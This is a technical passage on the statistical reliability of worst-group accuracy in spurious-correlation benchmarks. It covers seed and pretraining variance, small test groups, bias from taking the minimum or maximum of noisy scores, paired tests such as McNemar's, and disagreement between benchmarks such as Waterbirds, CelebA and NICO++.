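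Fixing the seed does not always make a run repeatable. In *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?*, Qian, Pham and colleagues (2021) repeated training with the same network, data, settings, software, hardware and seed, and still got different models. This can happen because parallel processors add numbers in a varying order, which changes the rounding. Across 22 methods for reducing bias and five baselines, they found "fairness variance" of up to 12.6 percent, which appears to be the difference between the highest and lowest run, since a 2022 poster by Qian lists 39.9 and 27.3 beside it. The poster also describes a bias score that rose from 17.9 to 20.4 percent on a rerun, crossing a 20 percent threshold from a US legal case.

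The poster also reports that 53 of 154 bias-reduction experiments had more variable fairness scores than their baselines. ERM's spread may therefore be a poor estimate of a new method's.

### Why rare groups vary more than the average

If accuracy on waterbirds on land falls by 10 points, the usual weighted average of group accuracies falls by only 0.12 points, while worst-group accuracy can fall by the full 10. Gains in one group can also offset losses in another in that average. Ganesh and colleagues could shift accuracy between groups in a single epoch just by reordering the training examples, with little effect on overall accuracy.

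Predictions for rare groups are also less stable, probably because few training examples constrain them. Ganesh and colleagues measured the share of people whose predicted class changed at least once after epoch 100, when overall accuracy had already settled. That share was almost twice as high among high-income women, the rarest group, as in any other group.

In *Fair Comparison*, Gwilliam, Teuscher and colleagues (2021) found similar instability in image models. They trained ten ResNet-50 networks on each of five datasets, always from the same pretrained weights. On a dataset of 555 categories of North American birds, accuracy on a single category could differ by 35 points between two runs. Overall accuracy usually varies much less. The blog post *Optimal Seeds* (2021) cites an experiment by David Picard in which the best and worst of 10,000 seeds differed by close to two points. If those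 scores were roughly normally distributed, their standard deviation was about 0.26 points.

Gwilliam and colleagues also varied the number of training images per species in the photo collection that supplied the birds for Waterbirds. The spread between runs depended more on the size of the smallest class than on the total number of images. This supports the idea that scarcity causes instability, but difficulty probably contributes too, since rare groups also tend to be hard to classify. A group with 99 percent accuracy has little room to vary, while a group with 70 percent accuracy is likely to have many examples near the decision boundary.

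### How little three runs show

Suppose that a method's scores follow a normal distribution with true mean $\mu$ and true standard deviation $\sigma$, and that $n$ runs give a mean $\bar{x}$ and standard deviation $s$. The 95 percent confidence intervals are

$$s\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{0.975}}} \le \sigma \le s\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{0.025}}}, \qquad \mu = \bar{x} \pm t_{0.975}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

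Here $\chi^2$ and $t$ stand for percentiles of the chi-squared and Student's t distributions with $n-1$ degrees of freedom.

| Runs | Interval for the true standard deviation | Interval for the true mean |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 to 6.3 times the observed one | ± 2.5 observed standard deviations |
| 5 | 0.6 to 2.9 times | ± 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.7 to 1.8 times | ± 0.7 |

A score of 90.0 ± 1.0 from three runs is compatible with a true mean from 87.5 to 92.5 and a true standard deviation as high as 6.3. With five runs, as in the rerun by Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, the true standard deviation could still be almost three times the reported one.

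Misleadingly small values are common with three runs. The probability that the observed standard deviation is less than a fraction $c$ of the true one is

$$P(s < c\,\sigma) = 1 - e^{-c^2}.$$

This gives a 22 percent chance that $s$ is less than half of $\sigma$, and a 4 percent chance that it is less than a fifth. With five runs, the chances are 9 percent and 0.3 percent.

Chance can also make equally stable methods look very different. If 20 methods had the same true standard deviation and three runs each, the largest observed standard deviation would typically be about ten times the smallest. In SubpopBench, which compared 20 methods with three seeds each, ERM's standard deviation on Waterbirds (4.7) was more than 20 times DFR's (0.2). If two methods chosen in advance were equally stable, chance would produce a ratio that large only about 0.4 percent of the time. Between the most and least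 variable of 20 equally stable methods, a ratio that large would occur about 12 percent of the time. DFR probably is more stable than ERM on Waterbirds, but the difference in their standard deviations is weaker evidence of this than it appears.

These calculations assume that scores are normally distributed. If runs occasionally fail, the reported spread can understate the true variation even more. For example, if one run in five fails badly, a set of three runs will contain no failures about half the time.

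### Variation from pretraining

Running more seeds does not capture variation from sources that stay fixed across those seeds. For the text benchmarks, most researchers download the same published copy of BERT, so their reported spreads leave out variation from pretraining. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) repeated BERT's pretraining 25 times with different initial weights and data orders, which allowed them to measure this variation.

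In one test, they fine-tuned each of the 25 networks five times on MultiNLI. They then compared predictions on ordinary examples and on HANS, a test set in which superficial cues, such as shared words, often suggest the wrong answer.

| Test examples | Agreement between models with the same pretraining | Agreement between models with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MultiNLI | 93.6% | 90.1% |
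| HANS, where the cue misleads | 88.3% | 81.9% |

Accuracy on the misleading HANS examples varied by nearly 20 points depending on the pretraining seed. Someone who fine-tuned only one pretrained BERT model, even many times, would miss most of this range.

Sellam and colleagues found the same contrast in a test of how models match pronouns to people. Accuracy varied little across pretraining seeds, at 62.6 ± 1.2 percent, but a measure of gender bias, the correlation between a model's behavior and the real share of women in each occupation, ranged from 0.1 to 0.7.

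They trained five pronoun models on top of each pretrained network and averaged the five bias scores. These averages had a standard deviation of 0.11 across pretrained networks. If pretraining had made no difference, it would have been about 0.05. For $n$ training runs on one pretrained network, the variance of the average is

$$\sigma_{\text{pretraining}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{training}}^2}{n}.$$

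Extra runs reduce only the second term, and the spread between runs estimates only $\sigma_{\text{training}}$. Based on the rounded figures, pretraining accounted for at least two-thirds of the total variance in bias.

Ignoring one source of error can change a conclusion. Sellam and colleagues compared two ways of reducing the bias and found a difference of 0.064. The p-value was 0.005 when they accounted only for variation between pretraining seeds, 0.053 when they accounted only for the limited number of test occupations, and 0.132 when they accounted for both.

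Sharing one pretrained network is less of a problem when comparing two methods, since both start with the same advantage or handicap. Sellam and colleagues compared each network before and after extra training on sentences with swapped pronouns, and found an average reduction in bias of 0.162 (p = 0.001), even though the two sets of scores overlapped. They needed many pretrained networks to show this, because with only one they could not have known whether the benefit was particular to that network.

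The published seed spreads for worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI are probably too small as well, because that metric, like HANS and the pronoun test, depends on examples where a superficial cue misleads the model. The exact numbers do not carry over, since HANS and the pronoun test are not among the worst-group benchmarks.

### A standard deviation of exactly zero

Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (November 2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, give an extreme example. They froze four networks and fitted new last layers on Waterbirds and CelebA, running each of five methods with five seeds per network and dataset, for 200 runs in total. The standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across seeds was exactly zero in every setting for ERM and automatic feature reweighting (AFR), and up to 2.7 points for the other three methods.

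The zeros occur because ERM and AFR fit the last layer as a logistic regression with L-BFGS, which is deterministic. Given the same features, it returns the same layer every time. DFR also uses L-BFGS, but its random balanced subsets can change with the seed.

All five seeds used the same frozen network, so a spread of zero doesn't measure how much ERM would vary if someone trained the network again. Another experiment by Octadion and colleagues gives some idea of that variation. They fine-tuned the whole ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with five seeds and fitted an ERM last layer each time. They report the spread for coverage instead of accuracy. Coverage is how often the set of possible labels that the model outputs for an image contains the right one. With one threshold for all groups, worst-group coverage had a standard deviation of 4.8 points after ERM fine-tuning and 1.2 after group DRO. The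 last-layer solver was deterministic, so this variation came from the rest of the network.

A spread of zero also did not bring the scores close to published ones. This table gives worst-group accuracy in percent for the ResNet-50.

| Method | Waterbirds, this study | Waterbirds, published | CelebA, this study | CelebA, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 51.0 | 72.6 | 41.6 | 47.2 |
| DFR | 81.2 | 92.9 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
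| AFR | 68.6 | 90.4 | 43.4 | 82.0 |
| Group DRO | 65.4 | 91.4 | 75.7 | 88.9 |

Octadion and colleagues took the published figures from the 2023 paper that introduced AFR. That paper's ERM and group DRO scores match those in the JTT paper, so these baselines were probably copied.

The study explains most of the gaps. The researchers deliberately kept the training of their ResNet-50 simple, using ten epochs and, for CelebA, only 30,000 of the 162,770 training images. The published group DRO scores come from training the whole network, and the published DFR and AFR scores start from a stronger network. The researchers also measured accuracy on a pooled evaluation set instead of the usual test set. On CelebA, AFR broke down with some of the networks, classifying about 86 percent of images as blond when only about 15 percent are.

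Excluding runs also reduced the reported spread. Octadion and colleagues set a minimum worst-group accuracy for each method in advance and excluded 33 of the 200 runs from their main analysis for falling below it. Two of these were group DRO runs on CelebA with the ResNet-50, which scored 67.6 and 68.3 percent. The mean over all five seeds was 75.7, so the other three must have averaged about 80.9. The standard deviation over all five is at least 7.1 points, so the stated maximum standard deviation of 2.7 cannot include both low runs. The researchers list every exclusion, but anyone who quoted only the 2.7 would miss how unstable group DRO was in this setting.

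Even the deterministic results changed slightly on a rerun. A separate run of AFR on CelebA scored 0.7 points lower than the first, although the standard deviation across seeds was zero. On a second machine, worst-group coverage changed in 305 of 2,400 evaluations, by at most 1.3 points. Math libraries can differ in how they round the last digit, which can move a few images across a threshold.

The data split affected the results more than the seed did. Octadion and colleagues repeatedly split the evaluation images in half, using one half to set thresholds and the other for testing. With the ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and a separate threshold for each group, worst-group coverage had a standard deviation of 2.6 points across splits and 0.3 across seeds. Coverage is a different measure from accuracy, but the result shows how much variation a study can miss by using a single split.

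### Small spreads that hold up over more runs

Some methods do give consistent results over a larger number of seeds, at least under the conditions tested. Wang and colleagues ran ProME on Waterbirds with ten seeds and got a standard deviation of 0.62 points. The 95 percent interval for the true standard deviation is about 0.4 to 1.1 points.

Wang and colleagues' headline result, 93.1 ± 0.3, uses only three seeds and makes the method look twice as stable. Part of the difference arises because they report the population standard deviation, which divides by $n$ instead of $n-1$. With three runs, this makes the value 18 percent smaller, and the usual formula would give about 0.37. The rest could easily be chance, though the headline runs also used a different setting for how often one part of the method updates.

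The runs for all ten seeds started from the same ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 and fitted the final layer on the same validation images, so the 0.62 does not include the effect of other pretrained weights or another sample of validation images. Wang and colleagues do not list what the seeds changed, but data order and the initial weights of new layers are likely.

Much of the stability comes from fitting the last layer on validation images. Fitting it on training images instead, with the same trained networks, made the standard deviation four times as large. The networks therefore differed from seed to seed, but refitting on the validation set removed most of the effect of those differences on worst-group accuracy.

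Refitting does not always reduce the spread. In a smaller experiment with three seeds per variant, it cut the standard deviation from 3.4 to 1.0 points for one variant of ProME but raised it from 1.0 to 1.7 for another. A version close to the main method had a standard deviation of 1.75 points after refitting. If its true spread were the same as in the ten-seed experiment, a value that high would occur by chance only about 1 percent of the time.

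The method's stability also depends on the data. Over ten seeds, the standard deviation was 0.30 points on CivilComments but 5.48 points on digits with misleading colors. For CelebA, the paper reports 0.51 in one place and 0.82 in another.

### Finding the reason for a tiny spread

A reader can often narrow down the explanation from a paper's description of its runs.

| Possible reason | What to check |
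|---|---|
| Deterministic training | Whether the solver makes any random choices |
| A shared backbone | Whether each seed retrains the network or only refits its last layer |
| Few runs | The number of runs, and whether the formula divides by $n$ or $n-1$ |
| Dropped runs | Whether the researchers excluded failed runs, and whether the spread includes them |
| Real stability | Whether the spread stays small over ten or more runs that retrain the network |

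The comparison table in Wang and colleagues' paper gives a worst-group accuracy of 92.9 ± 0.0 on Waterbirds for GSR, a method that reweights examples before retraining the last layer. SubpopBench gives 63.8 ± 0.0 for DFR on MultiNLI without group labels. Both methods refit only the last layer, so the spreads could easily be this small if all seeds shared one trained network. The methods might also be very stable, but testing that would require retraining the network for each seed.

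## Error from small test groups and from taking a minimum

Retraining a network with new seeds shows how much its score depends on the training run, but every run uses the same test images. CelebA's test set has only 180 blond men, usually the worst group, so misclassifying one of them lowers worst-group accuracy by 0.56 percentage points. The same network would probably score differently on another sample of 180 blond men. Reporting the lowest of several uncertain group accuracies adds a further error, which tends to make the score too low.

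### The binomial standard deviation

Suppose a trained model would correctly classify a fraction $p$ of all the images that could belong to a group. If the $n$ test images are independent draws from that group, each is correct with probability $p$ and adds $p(1-p)$ to the variance of the number correct, $K$. The accuracy is $K/n$, so its standard deviation is

$$\text{SD}\left(\frac{K}{n}\right) = \frac{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}{n} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

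Nobody knows $p$, so researchers use the measured accuracy instead. For group DRO's 88.9 percent on CelebA, this gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.889 \times 0.111}{180}} = 0.023,$$

or 2.3 points, which is the uncertainty that Sagawa and colleagues print. The formula reproduces all nine of the worst-group uncertainties in their main comparison:

| Benchmark | Test examples in smallest group | ERM | Group reweighting | Group DRO |
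|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 642 | 63.7 (1.9) | 88.0 (1.3) | 91.4 (1.1) |
| CelebA | 180 | 47.8 (3.7) | 83.3 (2.8) | 88.9 (2.3) |
| MultiNLI | 886 | 66.4 (1.6) | 64.8 (1.6) | 77.7 (1.4) |

*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), a study of methods like DFR, gives the group sizes. The CelebA scores support its count of 180, since 86, 150 and 160 correct answers out of 180 round to 47.8, 83.3 and 88.9 percent. The study lists 2,225 landbirds on each background, which is probably a misprint for 2,255, because the original bird collection has 5,794 test images.

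The 95 percent confidence interval for group DRO's true accuracy on blond men extends about two standard deviations either way, from 84 to 93 percent. Even this may be too narrow, because CelebA has about 20 photographs per celebrity. The 180 images probably show far fewer than 180 men, and a model that gets one photograph of a man wrong is more likely to get his others wrong.

On CivilComments, the uncertainty depends on how researchers define the groups. The smallest of the 16 groups in the *WILDS* version has roughly 500 test comments, which gives a standard deviation of about 2 points at 70 percent accuracy. With four broad groups based on whether a comment mentions any identity, the smallest has 6,455 comments and the standard deviation is 0.6 points.

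### Why more seeds do not help

Averaging over many seeds gives a precise estimate of a method's accuracy on these test images, but it cannot show whether the images happen to be easy or hard.

Suppose that out of 180 blond men, a method's models always classify 150 correctly, always get 10 wrong, and get the other 20 right in half of the runs. The average accuracy is 88.9 percent. If $p_i$ is the share of runs that get image $i$ right, the uncertainty that remains after infinitely many runs is

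$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(p_i)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.071}{180}} = 0.020.$$

Unlimited retraining therefore reduces the standard deviation only from 2.3 to 2.0 points. If every run made the same mistakes, retraining wouldn't reduce it at all.

The standard deviation across seeds can be smaller than the binomial standard deviation due to the test group's size. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues reported a worst-group accuracy of 86.9 ± 1.1 for group DRO on CelebA over five seeds, while the binomial standard deviation at that accuracy is 2.5 points.

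### Comparing two models on the same images

Two models usually face the same test set, and an image that is hard for one is often hard for the other. This shared difficulty cancels out in a paired comparison, which looks only at the images where one model is right and the other wrong. Suppose models A and B give these results on the 180 blond men:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 148 | 12 |
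| A wrong | 6 | 14 |

A scores 88.9 percent and B scores 85.6. If $b$ is the number of images that only A gets right and $c$ the number that only B gets right, the gap is $(b-c)/n = 6/180$, or 3.3 points. Its standard error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{18 - 0.2}}{180} = 0.023.$$

Treating the two scores as if they came from separate test sets would give 3.5 points instead of 2.3.

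McNemar's test uses the same counts. If the models were equally good, each of the 18 disagreements would be equally likely to favor either one. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 6, in either direction, would then be about 0.24, so this gap could easily be chance. For a p-value below 0.05, A would need to win at least 14 of the 18, a gap of at least 5.6 points.

Readers usually can't run this test because papers print only accuracies. Scores of 88.9 and 85.6 percent would also result if A were right on every image that B got right and on six more, which would give a p-value of 0.03. If the models never failed on the same image, the same scores would give a p-value of about 0.46. A copied baseline score has the same problem because it doesn't show which images the older model got wrong.

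McNemar's test compares two trained models. To conclude that one training method is better than another, researchers also need to account for variation between seeds.

### Test sets too small for the claimed gains

In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) estimated the smallest true improvement that would give a significant result in 80 percent of experiments on standard language benchmarks, using McNemar's test and typical rates of agreement between models. They then compared this improvement with the average gain in papers that claimed a new best result.

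| Test set | Examples | Smallest detectable gain | Average gain claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI (pronoun resolution) | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC (paraphrase detection) | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 (movie review sentiment) | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| MultiNLI, standard split | 9,796 | 0.67 | 0.97 |

They also estimated that only 46 percent of the published comparisons had an 80 percent chance of detecting the expected gain. These figures are for accuracy on whole test sets. MultiNLI is large enough by this standard, but the smallest group in its worst-group split has only 886 examples.

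A similar calculation gives the smallest detectable gain on the worst-group benchmarks. If exactly one of the two models is right on 10 percent of a group's test examples, as in the blond-hair example, that gain is about 6.6 points on CelebA, 3.5 on Waterbirds and 3.0 on MultiNLI. Averaging several runs of each method would lower these figures somewhat, but they would still exceed the leads of a point or less that recent papers report.

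Small test sets also exaggerate the gains that do reach significance. If a method truly improves accuracy on blond men by 2 points, the improvement will be significant on a test of 180 images only if the measured gain is about 4.6 points or more. The better method also has roughly a one-in-five chance of scoring lower.

*Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?* (Ethayarajh, 2020) reached an even more pessimistic conclusion about differences between groups. In its example, a system that matches pronouns to people is 5 points more accurate on sentences that fit gender stereotypes. Showing this gap with 95 percent confidence would take more than 11,903 examples, 3.8 times as many as the 3,160 in WinoBias, then the largest dataset for the purpose. WinoBias was only large enough to confirm gaps of 9.75 points or more.

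These requirements are too strict because they come from Bernstein's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a given range and variance, and because Ethayarajh assumes the largest possible variance. An ordinary confidence interval for the difference between two equal halves of a dataset would need at most about 1,540 examples to confirm a 5-point gap. In the paper's test on MultiNLI, the 95 percent intervals contained the true value every time, even with 100 examples, which also suggests that they are wider than necessary. The concern still applies to worst-group accuracy, because 180 examples are too few by either method.

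### Why the minimum comes out too low

Suppose two groups have the same true accuracy $\mu$, and their measured accuracies $X_1$ and $X_2$ have independent normal errors with standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. The lower of two numbers is their average minus half the distance between them:

$$\min(X_1, X_2) = \frac{X_1 + X_2}{2} - \frac{|X_1 - X_2|}{2}.$$

The average is correct in expectation, but the distance is never negative. The difference $X_1 - X_2$ is normal with mean zero and variance $\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2$, so its expected absolute value is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation. Therefore

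$$E[\min(X_1, X_2)] = \mu - \frac{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx \mu - 0.4\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}.$$

It is reasonable to assume that errors are independent across groups for one trained model, because the groups contain different test images. *Exact Distribution of the Max/Min of Two Gaussian Random Variables* (Nadarajah and Kotz, 2008) collects exact formulas that also cover correlated errors.

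The ordinary ERM model in the JTT paper has two nearly tied groups on Waterbirds. It scored 72.6 percent on waterbirds on land and 73.3 on landbirds on water. With 642 and 2,255 test images, the binomial standard deviations are 1.8 and 0.9 points. If the true accuracies were equal, the expected worst-group accuracy would be

$$0.4 \times \sqrt{1.8^2 + 0.9^2} \approx 0.8$$

points too low. If they really differed by 0.7 points, the bias would be about 0.5 points. With a difference of 5 points it would almost vanish, because the same group would nearly always come last.

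Taking the minimum slightly favors methods that are much less accurate on one group than on the rest. ERM's worst group on CelebA is well below the others, so its score has little bias, while a method that equalizes the groups creates ties, which bias its score downward. If all four Waterbirds groups had a true accuracy of 91.4 percent, the expected worst-group score would be about 0.9 points too low. Sagawa and colleagues came close to such a tie when they adjusted group DRO for group size, because the setting with the best worst-group validation accuracy also balanced the group accuracies.

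Averaging over seeds does not remove this bias either. Suppose one run scores 90 and 94 percent on two groups, and the next scores 94 and 90. Each run has a worst-group accuracy of 90 percent, so the average worst-group accuracy is 90, although the method averages 92 on each group.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same problem in measures of how much accuracy differs between groups. All six measures they tested, including the gap between the best and worst group, were too large on average. In a simulation that divided about 5,000 people into equal groups, the overestimate grew as the number of groups rose from five to 150, because each group became smaller.

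The variance of the measured accuracies $Y_k$ across $K$ groups shows why. If $\mu_k$ is a group's true accuracy and $\sigma_k$ its standard error, then

$$E[\text{Var}(Y)] = \text{Var}(\mu) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \sigma_k^2.$$

The last term is pure sampling error. Lum and colleagues estimate it and subtract it.

A bootstrap, which resamples the test data to estimate uncertainty, does not fix the bias by itself, because it adds a second round of sampling error to data that already contain one. In a simulation with 100 groups of 50 people, where every group had a true accuracy of 80 percent, the ordinary 95 percent interval for the variance between groups excluded the true value of zero in all 1,000 trials. After a correction for both rounds of error, the interval included zero in 99.7 percent of trials. On census data, ordinary intervals showed clear differences between racial and age groups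 in how often a model correctly identified high earners, but the corrected intervals included zero.

### The best of many candidates

Taking the highest of several noisy scores creates the opposite bias. Suppose 20 equally good methods each produce one model, and the difference in accuracy on the blond men between any two models has a standard error of 2.3 points. The highest score will still beat the average of the 20 by about 3 points.

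Test scores are biased in this way when researchers pick a winner by its test score, or when only methods that beat earlier test scores get published. Choosing hyperparameters on validation data does not cause this bias, because luck on the validation images does not carry over to the test images.

Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, measured both biases in the same experiment. They studied prompts (the written instructions given to a language model) rather than trained classifiers. A prompt optimizer is a program that rewrites a starting prompt many times and keeps the version that scores best on labeled examples. Researchers often judge optimizers by how much the best prompt improves worst-group accuracy over the starting prompt. This involves taking the highest score among prompts and the lowest among groups.

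They used three classification tasks:

| Task | Groups | Test examples | Optimized prompts | One-line edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments: is the comment toxic? | 8 identities | 3,584 | 25 | 11 |
| MultiNLI: do the sentences contradict each other? | 10 genres | 4,991 | 22 | 11 |
| Multilingual toxicity | 6 languages | 2,907 | 9 | 11 |

The one-line edits only made the starting prompt stricter or less strict. Google's Gemma 3 12B answered every question. Marchenko and Somov averaged each group's accuracies on the two classes and took the lowest average as the worst-group score.

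To find out how large a gain chance alone would produce, they resampled the test examples 4,000 times. For each resample, they calculated every prompt's gain over the starting prompt, subtracted its gain on the real test set to leave only noise, and recorded the largest result. They scored all prompts on the same resampled examples, which preserved the correlations between the prompts' scores.

| | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Multilingual toxicity |
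|---|---|---|---|
| Best gain in worst-group score | 1.9 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Average best gain from chance | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Gain that chance exceeds 5% of the time | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| p-value | 0.74 | 0.014 | 0.13 |

On CivilComments, the best of the 36 prompts gained less than chance alone would produce on average. Still, 31 of the prompts significantly changed accuracy on the worse of the two classes, with 14 raising it and 17 lowering it. They mostly reduced errors on one kind of comment, toxic or harmless, while adding errors on the other, and none significantly improved the average of the two class accuracies over the whole test. Only the MultiNLI gain was larger than chance could easily explain.

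The same problem appears in a check of the optimizers' choices of prompt on multilingual toxicity. On the test examples, the best prompt an optimizer had tried seemed to beat the one it returned by 2.1 points on average. When the researchers picked the best prompt using half of the examples and compared it with the returned prompt on the other half, it did 0.1 points worse.

### When the worst group changes

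The worst-group score can also hide a real improvement. On multilingual toxicity, Amharic was the worst language with the starting prompt, at 72.1 percent. One optimized prompt raised it to 78.2, a significant gain of 6.1 points (95 percent interval 2.3 to 10.1). But German fell from 77.7 to 74.5 and became the new worst group, so the worst-group score rose by only 2.4 points, which was not significant.

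Choosing Amharic because it scored lowest on the test set also used to measure its gain could exaggerate that gain, since bad luck may have lowered its starting score. Marchenko and Somov estimate that this effect accounts for less than 5% of the gain, and they had named Amharic as the likely worst language before collecting the data.

The drop in German may be noise, because it was not significant after correction for testing six languages. If German did get worse, the worst-group score correctly reflected it. The two measures can also rank prompts differently. Another optimized prompt raised Amharic by slightly less (5.5 points) but the worst-group score by more (3.4 points).

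On CivilComments, the typical prompt's worst group stayed the worst in only 47 percent of resamples, compared with 91 percent on MultiNLI and 93 percent on multilingual toxicity. Taking the minimum biased worst-group accuracy downward by 1.3 points on CivilComments and by about 0.1 on the other two. The 0.4 rule also gives a bias of about 1.3 points for two tied groups of 400 comments at 67 percent accuracy, which is roughly the size and score of the worst groups on CivilComments.

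Instability makes findings harder to reproduce. The researchers repeatedly split each test set in half. When a difference between prompts had a 95 percent interval that excluded zero on one half, they checked whether it had the same sign on the other half. On CivilComments, the signs matched for only 60 percent of these differences in worst-group score, compared with 89 percent of those in average score over groups. No difference in worst-group score had an interval entirely above zero on one half and entirely below zero on the other.

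### More groups, fewer findings

To isolate the effect of the number of groups, Marchenko and Somov kept the MultiNLI examples and predictions fixed and divided the examples into random groups. When all the examples formed one group, 17 of the 22 optimized prompts were significantly better than the starting prompt, but with ten random groups, typically none were.

The average size of the gains did not change, but the confidence intervals widened roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{k}$ because each of the $k$ random groups has only $1/k$ of the examples. Since the groups were random, this loss of precision is not evidence about which kinds of example the prompts handle badly.

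Worst-group accuracy on real groups can still show improvements that whole-test accuracy misses. With the ten actual genres, two prompts significantly improved worst-group accuracy. The largest gain was 3.8 points, compared with 2.3 on the whole test, because the prompts helped the worst genre more than average.

The researchers wrote down 18 predictions before running their follow-up studies. Five held, nine failed and four held in part. For example, they expected the worst MultiNLI genre to change for at least eight of the 22 optimized prompts, but it changed for none. The researchers propose seven checks for a reported gain, partly because even people who study this noise closely have trouble predicting its effects.

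### What carries over to trained classifiers

The study's exact figures do not apply to spurious-correlation benchmarks. Its MultiNLI groups are genres such as fiction and transcribed speech, not combinations of a label and a negation word. Its test sets contain equal numbers of each label in every group, and it trains no network, so its results do not vary with the training seed. Four prompts that significantly improved the initially worst group with Gemma did not do so with two other language models, so even the real gains were specific to Gemma.

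The arithmetic also applies to trained classifiers, because it depends on the number of test examples and candidates, not on how the predictions were made. In some ways, the problem is worse for them, because retraining adds noise and the test groups can be smaller. CelebA's test set has 180 blond men, while each real group in the study has about 400 to 500 examples.

Marchenko and Somov also tested a definition closer to the usual one for worst-group accuracy, using 16 CivilComments groups that each share one identity and one label. The best gain was 6.5 points, but chance alone would give 4.2 on average (p = 0.15). Scores under this definition can also rise simply because the model becomes more or less strict. One prompt raised accuracy by 22 points on harmless comments that mention Black people, but the share of toxic ones it caught fell from 82 to 61 percent.

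The worst group can change in trained networks too. When Sagawa and colleagues ran group DRO without adjusting for group size, the smallest group, waterbirds on land, had the lowest accuracy. When the adjustment was too large, that group improved at the expense of larger ones such as landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy alone would not show that the smallest group was still improving.

None of these errors is large enough to explain the largest differences. In the original comparison on CelebA, ERM correctly classified 86 of the 180 blond men, and group DRO correctly classified 160. Chance could not plausibly explain a difference of 74 men, however much the two methods' mistakes overlap. By contrast, the 0.3-point lead on Waterbirds in one of the 2026 comparisons amounts to about two images out of 642.

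## Disagreement between benchmarks and errors in their labels

A method can outperform others on one dataset, even with new seeds and new test images, and lose that lead on another dataset. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, checked for this in the worst-group accuracies that Yang and colleagues published for SubpopBench. For each pair of benchmarks, they calculated Pearson's correlation $r$ between the methods' scores on the two. The correlation is 1 when the scores lie on a rising straight line, and negative when methods that do well on one benchmark tend to do badly on the other.

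Methods' scores on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated. Scores on Waterbirds were negatively correlated with scores on NICO++, which consists of photographs of 60 kinds of object in six contexts, such as grass or dim light. DFR, for example, had the best score on Waterbirds (91.0 percent) and the second worst on NICO++ (23.7 percent).

### One method can change the correlation

The published tables list 19 methods, few enough for a single one to have a large effect.

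| Benchmarks | $r$, all 19 methods | $r$, one method removed |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds and CelebA | 0.38 | 0.70 without MMD |
| Waterbirds and NICO++ | −0.15 | 0.18 without DFR |

MMD, which trains a network to produce similar features in every group, scored 83.9 percent on Waterbirds and 24.4 percent on CelebA. The two benchmarks agree fairly well if MMD is excluded. For Waterbirds and NICO++, the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.57 to 0.33, so its sign is uncertain.

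DFR's failure on NICO++ is probably real, because its average accuracy also fell, to 75.6 percent compared with 84.5 percent for ERM. But unlike in Waterbirds, some test groups in NICO++ have no training examples, because Yang and colleagues removed the rarest combinations of object and context from the training set. Rebalancing the training data cannot help with those groups.

### Three requirements for a benchmark

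Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a useful spurious-correlation benchmark:

- Ordinary training must fail on some group. They measure this by the standard deviation of an ERM model's accuracies across groups.
- Methods must get different scores. They measure this by the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
- The benchmark must agree with similar benchmarks and disagree with dissimilar ones.

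The third requirement needs a definition of "similar". Measuring how strongly the label and the spurious attribute go together isn't enough, because a model may find the attribute hard to detect or the true label easy to learn. Bell and colleagues therefore compare two trained models, one with ERM and one with a loss that gives rare groups more weight. Their difficulty measure is

$$K = \log \frac{P(Y_{\text{wg}} \mid X_{\text{wg}}, M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y_{\text{wg}} \mid X_{\text{wg}}, M_{\text{ERM}})},$$

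where $X_{\text{wg}}$ and $Y_{\text{wg}}$ are the inputs and correct labels of the worst test group. In words, $K$ is the logarithm of the probability that the reweighted model $M_{\text{RW}}$ gives to the correct labels, divided by the probability that the ERM model gives to them. A high $K$ means that discouraging use of the spurious attribute helps a lot. If $K$ is an average per example, which its small values suggest, the Waterbirds value of 1.32 means that the reweighted model typically gives the correct label 3.7 times as much probability.

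As intended, $K$ rose when Bell and colleagues strengthened the link between bird and background in altered copies of Waterbirds, and fell when they covered the backgrounds with noise. $K$ can also rank benchmarks differently from simpler measures. CelebA has a higher $K$ than Waterbirds, although its label and attribute are much less closely associated.

To test the third requirement, they plotted each benchmark's correlation with the others against the difference in $K$ and fitted a straight line. The last column below shows how much the correlation falls when the difference in $K$ grows by one.

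| Benchmark | $K$ | Spread across groups, ERM | Spread across methods | Fall in $r$ per unit of $K$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

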